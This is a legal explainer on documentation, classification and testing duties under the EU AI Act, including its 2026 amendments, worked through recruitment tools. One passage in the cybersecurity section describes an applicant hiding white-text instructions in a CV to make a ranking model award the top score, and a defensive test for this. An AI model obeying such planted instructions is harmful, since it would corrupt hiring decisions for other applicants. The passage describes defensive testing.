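# Documentation and assessment duties for AI systems under the EU AI Act

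## How the AI Act assigns duties, and when they apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages until August 2028. The Act binds companies and public bodies directly, without national laws to implement it. It also covers companies based outside the EU if they put a system on the EU market, or if they run a system abroad whose output is for use in the EU. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, or systems that exist only for scientific research. People who use AI privately have no duties under the Act.

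In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amending law is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems would have started to apply. Those rules now start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, a company that builds recruitment software, for example, can prepare for them but does not yet have to comply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial text by a law firm, merges the two laws and marks the changes.

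### A product-safety law applied to software

Much of the Act follows the pattern of EU law on physical products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe before selling it. Legislators write the requirements in general terms, and European standards organisations work out the technical detail. The manufacturer then tests the product, compiles a file of evidence and, in some sectors, pays an independent body to examine it. The manufacturer signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on the product. Public authorities later check products that are on sale.

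The AI Act repeats these steps for high-risk systems. Articles 8 to 15 set general requirements for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) that the Official Journal has cited, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing whether a system meets the requirements. Depending on the system, the provider either carries it out alone, which the Act calls internal control, or brings in a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. By drawing up the EU declaration of conformity, the provider takes responsibility for the result. Market surveillance authorities, the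 public bodies that check AI systems on the market, can later demand the technical documentation.

The product-safety model does not fit the AI Act everywhere, because product-safety law mostly protects health, safety and property, while the Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Engineers can test whether a lift cable holds before anyone buys the lift, but whether an exam-scoring tool treats pupils fairly depends partly on who sits the exam and what the school does with the score. That is one reason to put duties on organisations that use high-risk systems as well as on those that make them.

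### Four categories of system, and models apart

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* sort AI systems into four categories by risk. Article 5 prohibits certain practices. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Omnibus added the ninth, a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. High-risk systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. A third category, including chatbots and deepfake generators, is subject only to transparency duties, which require that people be told when they are talking to a machine or looking at artificial content. Everything else is unregulated. While preparing its original proposal, the Commission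 forecast that 85% of systems would fall into this last category.

Even AI systems described as "unregulated" fall under Article 4, which requires providers and deployers of AI systems in general to support the AI literacy of their staff, although since July 2026 they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The categories can also overlap, so a high-risk system that interacts with the public is subject to the transparency duties as well as the high-risk ones.

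General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall outside this scheme. They can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many different systems. A model alone is not a system, because it lacks components such as a user interface. Its developer therefore has a separate set of duties, regardless of what others build with it. These duties increase if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

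### Provider and deployer

The AI Act assigns duties according to two roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

A bank that builds a model to score its own loan applicants is both a provider and a deployer. It is a provider even though it never sells the model, because "putting into service" under Article 3(11) includes supply for the bank's own use. It is a deployer because its loan department uses the scores. As provider, the bank must compile the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment. As deployer, it must assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before first use. The bank would have the same duties if it hired a contractor to write the code,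 as long as it put the system into service under its own name. If it instead licensed a finished product from a software company, that company would have the provider's duties and the bank only the deployer's.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider then no longer counts as the system's provider, but it must still hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give the new provider access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Importers and distributors have lighter duties, mainly to check that the provider's paperwork and the CE marking are in place.

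### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by a product-safety law listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical example. The Omnibus narrowed this route. Software that only assists users, improves performance or controls quality for reasons unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The second applies if the system is intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Such a system is high-risk unless it qualifies for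 the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk.

The Act's requirements apply alongside existing product law for products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft; instead, the law of each sector is meant to include equivalent requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

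### The duties in one table

In the table, "release" means placing a system on the market or putting it into service. "High-risk dates" means 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. "Provider" and "deployer" mean the provider and deployer of a high-risk system unless a row specifies otherwise.

| Article | Who owes it | Document or act | When it is due | Applies from |
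|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Continuously | 2 February 2025 |
| 6(4), 49(2) | Provider who considers an Annex III system not high-risk | Written assessment; entry in the EU database | Before release | 2 December 2027 |
| 9 | Provider | Risk management system, including tests against metrics set in advance | From development to the end of the system's life | High-risk dates |
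| 10 | Provider | Data governance, including checks for bias | During development | High-risk dates |
| 11, 18 | Provider | Technical documentation | Before release; kept for 10 years | High-risk dates |
| 12, 19, 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Automatic logs, to the extent each controls them | Kept for at least six months | High-risk dates |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions for use | Supplied with the system | High-risk dates |
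| 14, 26(2) | Provider and deployer | Oversight measures (provider); competent, trained overseers with authority (deployer) | Before release; during use | High-risk dates |
| 17 | Provider | Quality management system | In place before release, then maintained | High-risk dates |
| 43 | Provider | Conformity assessment | Before release; again after a substantial modification | High-risk dates, in practice |
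| 47, 48 | Provider | EU declaration of conformity; CE marking | Before release | High-risk dates, in practice |
| 49(1) | Provider of an Annex III system | Entry in the EU database (a national register for critical infrastructure) | Before release | 2 December 2027, in practice |
| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions; monitoring; notice to workers and other affected people | Workers before first use; otherwise during use | High-risk dates |
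| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance | Fundamental rights impact assessment, with notice to the authority | Before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| 49(3) | Public authorities as deployers of Annex III systems | Registration of the use | Before first use | 2 December 2027, in practice |
| 50 | Providers and deployers of chatbots, content generators and similar systems | Notices to people; machine-readable marks on artificial content | At first contact, at the latest | 2 August 2026 |
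| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model | Kept up to date | 2 August 2025 |
| 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Evaluation of the model; assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Throughout the model's life | 2 August 2025 |
| 72 | Provider | Post-market monitoring of the system in use | After release | High-risk dates, in practice |
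| 73 | Provider | Report of a serious incident | After the incident | High-risk dates, in practice |

The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27). The articles on conformity assessment, declarations, registration and monitoring are outside those sections, so they formally kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* still shows that date in its consolidated text. The earlier date seems to make no practical difference. No system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so these articles have no systems to cover before then.

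### What applies now, and why the rest must wait

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the transparency rules since 2 August 2026. Providers whose content generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, also published by the Commission, explains that its powers over the most advanced models began on 2 August 2026. Most of the relevant companies had signed a voluntary code of practice by then. The AI Office,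 the Commission service that supervises these models, also supervises many systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems. Both the AI Office and national authorities can impose fines.

The rules for high-risk systems apply later than legislators first intended. The date for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Annex I systems now come under the rules on 2 August 2028, a year after the date for full roll-out in an earlier version of the European Commission's timeline.

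In the recitals to the amending law, legislators give late standards and late national authorities as their reasons. The two delays compound each other. Without a harmonised standard, a provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate level of accuracy" means, and it gets no presumption of conformity. For biometric systems, Article 43 requires the provider to use a notified body if neither a harmonised standard nor a substitute issued by the Commission exists. But only a national authority can designate a notified body, and member states had been due to name their authorities by August 2025. A company selling face-recognition software to private customers might therefore have needed an assessment that no organisation was yet authorised to carry out.

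That argument is much weaker for the rest of Annex III. Providers of recruitment, education or credit-scoring systems assess themselves under internal control whether or not standards exist. Late standards make this work more expensive and its outcome less certain, but providers can still do it. The case for delay for these systems is mainly about cost. The legislators argue that the obstacles risked raising the cost of implementation so much that keeping the original date was not justified.

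### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts providers and deployers of a high-risk system from the high-risk rules if the system reaches the market before those rules start to apply, unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers all copies of the same type and model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring product in November 2027, it can still sell that product to new customers in 2029 without a conformity assessment, provided the design stays the same.

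How long a provider keeps this exemption depends on how often its product changes. Article 3 does not define "significant change", but a recital in the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". A provider that reworks its software every few months will probably lose the exemption soon, while one that sells a stable scoring formula could keep it for many years.

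Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the systems' design has changed. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 31 December 2030, but under Article 111 that date applies to the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as its border databases. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to all systems, regardless of age.

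### The dispute over the delay

In consultations during 2025, companies and other stakeholders described problems in putting the Act into practice. The European Commission cited these problems when it argued for postponement, and said that the tools for compliance should be ready before the duties begin.

In November 2025, days before the Commission published its proposal, more than a hundred civil society organisations and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, signed an open letter opposing the wider package of digital reforms that contained the AI amendments. They called the package a rollback of fundamental rights.

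The objectors have a good point about the high-risk rules, and Article 111(2) strengthens it. The postponement leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for another 16 months. Because the cut-off for the exemption moves with the starting date, the postponement also lets every private-sector system launched in those months stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply in the meantime, but the Commission says in its overview of the Act that existing legislation is insufficient for the problems AI brings.

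The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and Council instead fixed calendar dates and told the Commission to have the support ready in time. If the standards are incomplete in December 2027, providers of Annex III systems will still have to comply, unless the legislators amend the Act again.

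## Three recruitment tools: deciding and recording whether a system is high-risk

Under the Act, providers decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk, and they must do so before compiling the documents required for high-risk systems. Two hiring tools can look much alike to a buyer even though only one is high-risk. Suppose an employer buys three tools in 2028. A converter puts CVs that arrive as scans, PDFs and web forms into a common format. A checker compares a recruiter's finished decisions with earlier ones and points out inconsistencies. A ranking tool scores applicants and puts them in order.

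The provider of each tool has to ask whether Annex III lists the tool's intended use, whether the tool meets one of the conditions for exemption in Article 6(3), and whether it profiles people, because profiling rules out the exemption. The Omnibus did not change these rules.

The most detailed reading of them is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, after the 2 February deadline set by Article 6(5). In early September the Commission's summary page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Some of the draft's examples may still change before the final version, which the Commission planned to adopt by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the vendor Secure Privacy. The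 final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

### Intended purpose

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Under Article 3(12), the instructions for use, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation all count towards establishing that purpose, so a provider cannot settle it with a sentence in a contract. If the provider advertises the converter in a brochure as a way to find the best candidates faster, the brochure is evidence that the provider intends the tool for selecting people.

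The European Commission applies this strictly to products with many uses. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Banning recruitment in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, calls this in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that the standard may be hard to meet. Many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for human resources work. If a provider excludes recruitment clearly and everywhere, but an employer still uses the chatbot to rank applicants, the provider's duties may pass to the employer under Article 25.

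### The CV converter

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. According to the European Commission, recruitment runs from the first search for candidates to the signing of a contract, and selection includes choosing freelancers.

The draft is not quite consistent about where the converter belongs. The Commission treats converting file formats as a task that falls within point 4(a) but can qualify for exemption. It also writes that tools which merely present facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may fall outside point 4(a) altogether. A cautious provider will assume that its converter is inside and turn to the four conditions. Any one of them is enough, as the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page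 makes clear. The system must be intended to:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task;
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a human properly reviews it; or
- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The converter fits condition (a) well, because a recital in the Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. It also fits condition (d), because the conversion happens before anyone assesses the applicant. The Commission accepts that both conditions can apply to the same task.

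The last check is whether the converter does any profiling. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. The converter processes a lot of personal data but does not evaluate anyone, so its provider can claim the exemption.

A small new feature could end a tool's exemption from high-risk status. The European Commission considers sorting degrees into standard categories a narrow procedural task. In its view, a tool goes beyond such a task if it labels information as more or less useful or attaches a score. For example, a CV converter becomes an evaluation tool if it adds a "match percentage" to each CV.

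The exemption depends on the system's intended task, and the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. Suppose the converter regularly garbles the names of foreign degrees, and recruiters pass over the applicants who hold them. The tool has harmed those applicants, but it may still be exempt because its intended task is only conversion. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, in light of the general rule that an exempt system must not materially influence decisions. It is much less clear how that rule applies when the influence comes from unintended errors.

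### The consistency checker

The European Commission places an audit of past hiring decisions within point 4(a) but exempts it under condition (c). That condition allows a tool more influence than the others do, since the checker may prompt a human to reopen a decision and even reverse it. In return, the Commission sets three limits:

- The recruiter must have completed the assessment before the checker examines it. A checker that comments while the recruiter is still reading applications does not qualify.
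- The checker may compare a decision with earlier ones, but it may not derive criteria from them and propose a new outcome.
- A human must review the result thoroughly, together with the material behind the original decision. The checker therefore has to give information about a discrepancy as well as flag it.

Condition (b) is a worse fit. The Commission does not count a change as an improvement if it alters the affected person's legal or economic position, as reversing a rejection does.

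The checker is still high-risk if it profiles people, and those people may be the recruiters. One of the Commission's examples is a system that looks for departures from earlier hiring patterns and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. Condition (c) could apply, but the system is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. Such a tool might also fall under point 4(b), which covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

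The hiring audit that the Commission exempts works on anonymised data and does not assess any identifiable recruiter or applicant. An employer can learn from it that its decisions are inconsistent, but not who made them. An employer that wants to know which recruiter keeps rejecting older applicants would probably need a high-risk system. That seems a pity, because such a system would do more to stop discrimination, but a recruiter could also lose their job because of a statistical pattern.

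It is less clear whether the checker may work with named applicants. If it reports that a rejected applicant had the same qualifications as three successful ones, it has arguably evaluated that applicant. The question doesn't arise in the hiring example because the data are anonymised. In a similar example about officials' past eligibility checks, the Commission finds no profiling and does not mention anonymisation. Until the final guidelines settle the point, a provider that relies on condition (c) would be wise to anonymise.

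### The ranking tool

The ranking tool analyses applications and evaluates candidates, so it falls within point 4(a). None of the four conditions applies. The European Commission does not count scoring and ranking as narrow procedural tasks. No human has yet made a decision that the tool could improve or compare with earlier ones. The tool's output is more than preparatory because it evaluates each individual case. Even if one of the conditions applied, the tool would still be high-risk, because predicting from personal data how well someone would do a job is profiling.

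According to the Commission, human involvement has no effect on whether a use is in Annex III, so a provider cannot rely on the fact that a recruiter makes the final choice. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, or that it improves work a human has already finished. Requiring human review does not change what the ranking tool does. Every high-risk system needs human oversight, so it would be odd if that oversight exempted a system from the rules.

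The Commission's example of a background-check tool supports this position. The tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk, and an employer that receives many applications may exclude the "high risk" group before anyone opens their files. In that case, a human nominally reviews the applications, but the tool's labels determine which ones are read.

An employment agency's system that ranks candidates for vacancies is high-risk, so the provider of the ranking tool must meet the full set of requirements, from risk management to conformity assessment. The Commission places a similar system outside point 4(a) if a jobseeker uses it to rank vacancies and only the jobseeker sees the result, because the employer has no control over it.

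### Tools that work together

Employers usually combine such tools. If a company sells the converter and the ranking tool as a package, the European Commission treats them as a single high-risk system, because their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The converter then loses the exemption it would have had alone. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked steps towards a high-risk purpose. Without this rule, a provider could split a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one.

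A converter can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not feed results that materially influence the examination of an individual case. This test is awkward for a product whose main attraction may be that other software can read its output. Suppose one company sells the converter and an employer connects it to another company's ranking tool. The rule on intended purpose counts against the first company if it advertises its product as a front end for ranking software. It has a much better case for the exemption if it advertises the product for human readers and does not support such connections. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how companies in a supply chain share responsibility.

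### What an exempt provider must record

The providers of the converter and the anonymised checker avoid the high-risk requirements, but they will still have to document their assessment before release (Article 6(4)), register the system in the EU database (Article 49(2)) and give the assessment to national authorities on request.

The assessment in the European Commission's draft has four parts. The provider of the converter would describe the converter's intended purpose, explain why it falls under point 4(a), state which conditions it meets and why, and explain why it does not profile anyone. A few pages might be enough for a simple converter. The provider of the checker would need to say more about profiling, including which data the tool receives and whether its reports can identify a recruiter.

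The registration form requires less information. The current version, on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, requires the names and contact details of the provider and any representative, the trade name, the intended purpose, the condition or conditions claimed, and whether the system is still on the market. The Omnibus deleted two other items from section B of the annex: a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk (point 7) and a list of the member states where it was available (point 9). The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the original wording of both.

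In a recital to the Omnibus, the EU's legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but want it to be simpler and more proportionate. Simplification saves providers little work, since they must write down their reasons anyway and could copy a summary into the form. The public loses more, because an applicant or a trade union can see that the provider of a checker relies on condition (c), but not why it thinks the condition applies or whether the tool is on sale in their country.

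### Who checks the provider's judgement

One objection is that the company decides whether its own tool is exempt, and saves money if it is. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, many organisations have looked to Article 6(3) as a possible way out of high-risk status. No authority has to approve the exemption before the tool is released. Deployers of an exempt system also have none of the high-risk duties, including keeping logs, so if a tool is wrongly treated as exempt, there may be little evidence to reveal the mistake.

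Defenders of these rules can point to later checks. The database is meant to be public, free and searchable, according to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, so rivals, journalists and trade unions can look for implausible claims. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can evaluate a system that it suspects of being high-risk and order the provider to bring it into compliance. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The provider must write its assessment before release, which should stop it from inventing reasons once an inspection begins. Defenders can also argue that it would be strange to require outside approval for a converter when even the provider of the ranking tool assesses its own conformity.

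This reply works well against crude abuse, because if a provider registers a tool that "ranks applicants" as a preparatory task, anyone who reads the entry can see the problem. It works less well for a checker whose exemption depends on what its reports reveal about individual recruiters. The public entry no longer gives the reasons for the exemption, so an authority has to ask for the full assessment, which requires staff and some cause for suspicion.

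Registration also cannot expose a provider that decides its tool falls outside Annex III. Article 6(4) applies only to systems that Annex III covers, so this provider does not have to register the tool or write down its reasons. The converter's provider could argue that its product falls outside Annex III because it merely presents facts, and the European Commission's draft gives this argument some support. The Commission encourages employers to check the database before they buy an exempt system. If a recruitment tool is not listed there, an employer would do well to ask the seller why.

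## An applicant-ranking system: the risk assessment, the tests and the technical file

No exemption covers the ranking tool, so its provider must meet every requirement for high-risk systems if it releases the tool after the rules start to apply. In this example, the provider is a software company with 60 employees. It pays for online access to another company's large language model and builds the tool around that model rather than training its own.

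*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of product into five stages. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores each applicant's fit with the job and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision. A language model can do several of these steps at once, which saves the company work but makes it harder to trace the cause of a bad score.

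### Risk management

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, and adopt measures against them. This process continues throughout the tool's life, and the company repeats the steps if data from the tool's use reveal further risks.

Most of the ranking tool's risks concern fundamental rights. The model might give lower scores to people with career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers, or to people who write German as a second language. If employers use the tool to choose apprentices, the company must also consider applicants under 18. The risk assessment also covers foreseeable misuse. For example, a recruiter with 400 applications may well read only the top 20, whatever the instructions recommend.

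The Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is, but it sets no scale for either. Wrongly rejecting one applicant is less severe than a surgical error, but a popular ranking tool could make that mistake thousands of times a year.

Article 9 sets an order for the measures. The company must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. To address career breaks, it could remove employment dates before the model scores a CV. It could then have the tool show recruiters a random sample of low-ranked applications, and explain in the instructions why they should read them. A warning in the instructions would not be enough on its own if the company could have changed the design.

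The wording is less clear about misuse. Article 9(2) requires measures against risks that arise when people use the system as intended, and mentions misuse only in the step on estimating risks. On a literal reading, the company would have to evaluate the risk that recruiters read only the top 20 applicants, but would not have to reduce it. The legislators can't have meant this, because according to a recital, providers should also mitigate the risks of foreseeable misuse.

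At the end of each round, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who decides this or by what standard. Because providers of recruitment systems assess their own conformity, the company makes this judgement itself, although an authority can later disagree. The applicants who bear the risk need not have any say. The recital only calls for providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant".

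### Test data and sensitive data

The company must test the tool on applications before release. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data. If developing a system does not involve training a model, the criteria apply only to the test data. Punzi and colleagues follow this lighter rule for a tool built on a bought-in model, and their questions on Article 10 concern test data. Their reading is sensible because the company cannot inspect data it has never had, but the wording does not settle whether it is correct, since somebody did train the language model. If the lighter rule applies, nobody has to show under Article 10 that the model's training data were suitable for recruitment, so much depends on the company's own tests.

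Test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Testing a tool for German hospitals on CVs from English-speaking software engineers would reveal little about how well it works for those hospitals. The company must also record where the data came from and the original purpose of collecting them, look for biases, and state what it assumes the data measure. The assumptions deserve the most attention. If the company counts an applicant as "good" because a recruiter once hired them, the test measures agreement with past recruiters, including their prejudices. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask how the provider chose its labels and the people who applied them, and whether it included a variety of perspectives.

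To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company needs to know which applicants belong to it. EU data protection law generally prohibits the processing of such "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership. Sex and age are not on the list, so the company can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules. For the special categories it can use Article 4a, which the Omnibus inserted in place of Article 10(5). The article allows a provider to process them where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

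- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider restricts re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
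- Its data protection records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Under the first condition, the company should try synthetic CVs before real ones. It can submit the same CV twice, changing only the name, and compare the scores. This would reveal bias based on names, but it could miss patterns in real careers, such as which schools members of a minority attended.

If the company then needs real data, the ban on access by other parties is a problem, because the language model runs on its supplier's computers. The company can keep the ethnic labels on its own servers, send out only the CVs and match the scores to the labels afterwards. But a CV may mention a disability or a post in a trade union, and Article 4a contains no guidance on how to deal with that. The company would avoid the problem by running an openly available model on its own servers.

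The EU's legislators explain in a recital to the Omnibus that Article 4a should apply before the high-risk duties, so that providers can prepare. The article also extends the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. An employer may therefore run its own check for ethnic bias under the same conditions, but Article 4a does not require it to.

### A worked test

The numbers in this example are invented. The company collects 2,000 past applications, 1,200 from men and 800 from women. Experienced recruiters, who have not seen the tool's scores, rate 480 of the men and 240 of the women as qualified. The tool then shortlists everyone above a certain score.

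Article 9 requires providers to fix metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before they test. The company has written down three limits. The share of women who are shortlisted must be at least 80% of the share of men who are. This is a rule of thumb from American employment practice and does not appear in the Act. The rate at which the tool misses qualified applicants may differ between the sexes by at most five percentage points, and the same limit applies to the rate at which it shortlists unqualified ones.

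The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If the company repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

| Measure | Men | Women | Women compared with men | Limit | Entry in the technical file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants shortlisted | 432 of 1,200: 36.0% (33.3 to 38.7) | 224 of 800: 28.0% (24.9 to 31.1) | Ratio 0.78 (0.68 to 0.89) | At least 0.80 | Failed; the company reopens the risk of unequal shortlisting |
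| Qualified applicants missed | 120 of 480: 25.0% (21.1 to 28.9) | 66 of 240: 27.5% (21.9 to 33.1) | +2.5 points (−4.3 to 9.3) | At most 5 points apart | Passed, with a note that the true gap could be larger than the limit |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 72 of 720: 10.0% (7.8 to 12.2) | 50 of 560: 8.9% (6.6 to 11.3) | −1.1 points (−4.3 to 2.2) | At most 5 points apart | Passed |

After the tool fails the shortlisting test, the company looks for the cause. It can run an ablation test, which removes one feature of the CVs at a time to see how the scores change. If removing employment dates narrows the gap, the company changes the design and tests the tool again on new applications, because a tool adjusted to one set of CVs may do well only on that set. Annex IV requires "all test reports", dated and signed, so the reports of both the failed and the successful test stay in the file.

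The pass on missed applicants is weakly supported, because the sample contains only 240 qualified women. If the rates stayed the same, the company would need about 15,000 applications to bring the whole interval below five points. A firm with 60 employees may not be able to get that many.

Whether the tool passes also depends on how the company uses the intervals. If the company compares only the estimates with the limits, the tool fails on shortlisting and passes on both kinds of error, as in the table. If it requires the whole interval to lie within the limit, the tool also fails on missed applicants. If it records a failure only when the whole interval lies outside the limit, the tool passes every test. The phrase "probabilistic thresholds" fits all three rules.

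### Choosing the metric

The tool fails on shortlisting but makes errors at similar rates for men and women. Both results can be true at once because the recruiters rated 40% of the men as qualified and only 30% of the women. The share of a group that reaches the shortlist is:

share qualified × (1 − rate of missed applicants) + share unqualified × rate of wrongly shortlisted applicants

For the men, this gives 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 36%. If the tool had the same error rates for women, it would shortlist 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 29.5% of them. So 6.5 points of the 8-point gap between men and women come from the recruiters' ratings, and only 1.5 come from the difference in the tool's error rates.

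The tool's fairness therefore depends a lot on the fairness of the ratings. If a smaller share of the women than of the men in this sample were qualified, the company can argue that the tool mostly reflects the applicants, and that forcing the shortlisting rates closer together would mean more errors. If the recruiters underrated women, the error rates won't reveal the unfairness, because they are calculated as if the ratings were correct. Comparing shortlisting rates doesn't require that assumption, but it ignores real differences between applicants. The test cannot show which explanation is right.

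The Act doesn't set a figure for how accurate a system must be. Article 9 requires metrics "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the European Commission's *Article 15* page refers to an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. Leaving a figure out of the law is reasonable, because no single threshold could suit recruitment, exam scoring and surgery. But it lets a company that knows its product well choose the measure that the product is most likely to pass.

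The Act limits this by requiring the company to choose its metrics before the test and to explain in the file why they are appropriate. But the company does not have to deposit its thresholds with anyone outside, so an assessor has to rely on the company's own dated records. Passing the test would not protect an employer from a discrimination claim. EU equality law sets no fixed ratio, and a claim depends on whether a practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it.

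### Errors and attacks

Article 15 also covers cybersecurity and robustness, meaning resilience to errors and faults. To test robustness, the company could submit the same CV several times, as a PDF and as a scan, with and without typing errors, and measure how far its rank moves. It also needs a plan for when the supplier's model is unavailable. If the tool goes on learning after release, for example from which applications recruiters open, the company must guard against feedback loops. Recruiters would rarely open applications with low ranks, and the tool could use that as evidence for ranking them low.

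For cybersecurity, the article lists types of attack, including inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. An applicant might add a line in white text, invisible to a recruiter, telling the model to award the highest score. The company can add such lines to a few hundred test CVs and count how many rise in the ranking. As with accuracy, the article sets no pass mark. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which had received little attention until then.

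If the tool also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software, meeting that law's essential cybersecurity requirements can also satisfy those in Article 15 of the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, this applies if both the tool and the company's processes meet the requirements, and only as far as the tool's declaration of conformity under that law covers those of Article 15. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the company still has to test for both.

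### Logs and instructions for employers

The tool must record events automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. A guide to record-keeping by aai-institute confirms that the Act does not specify which data to log in general, and suggests engineering practices for each purpose, such as giving every data set a unique identifier.

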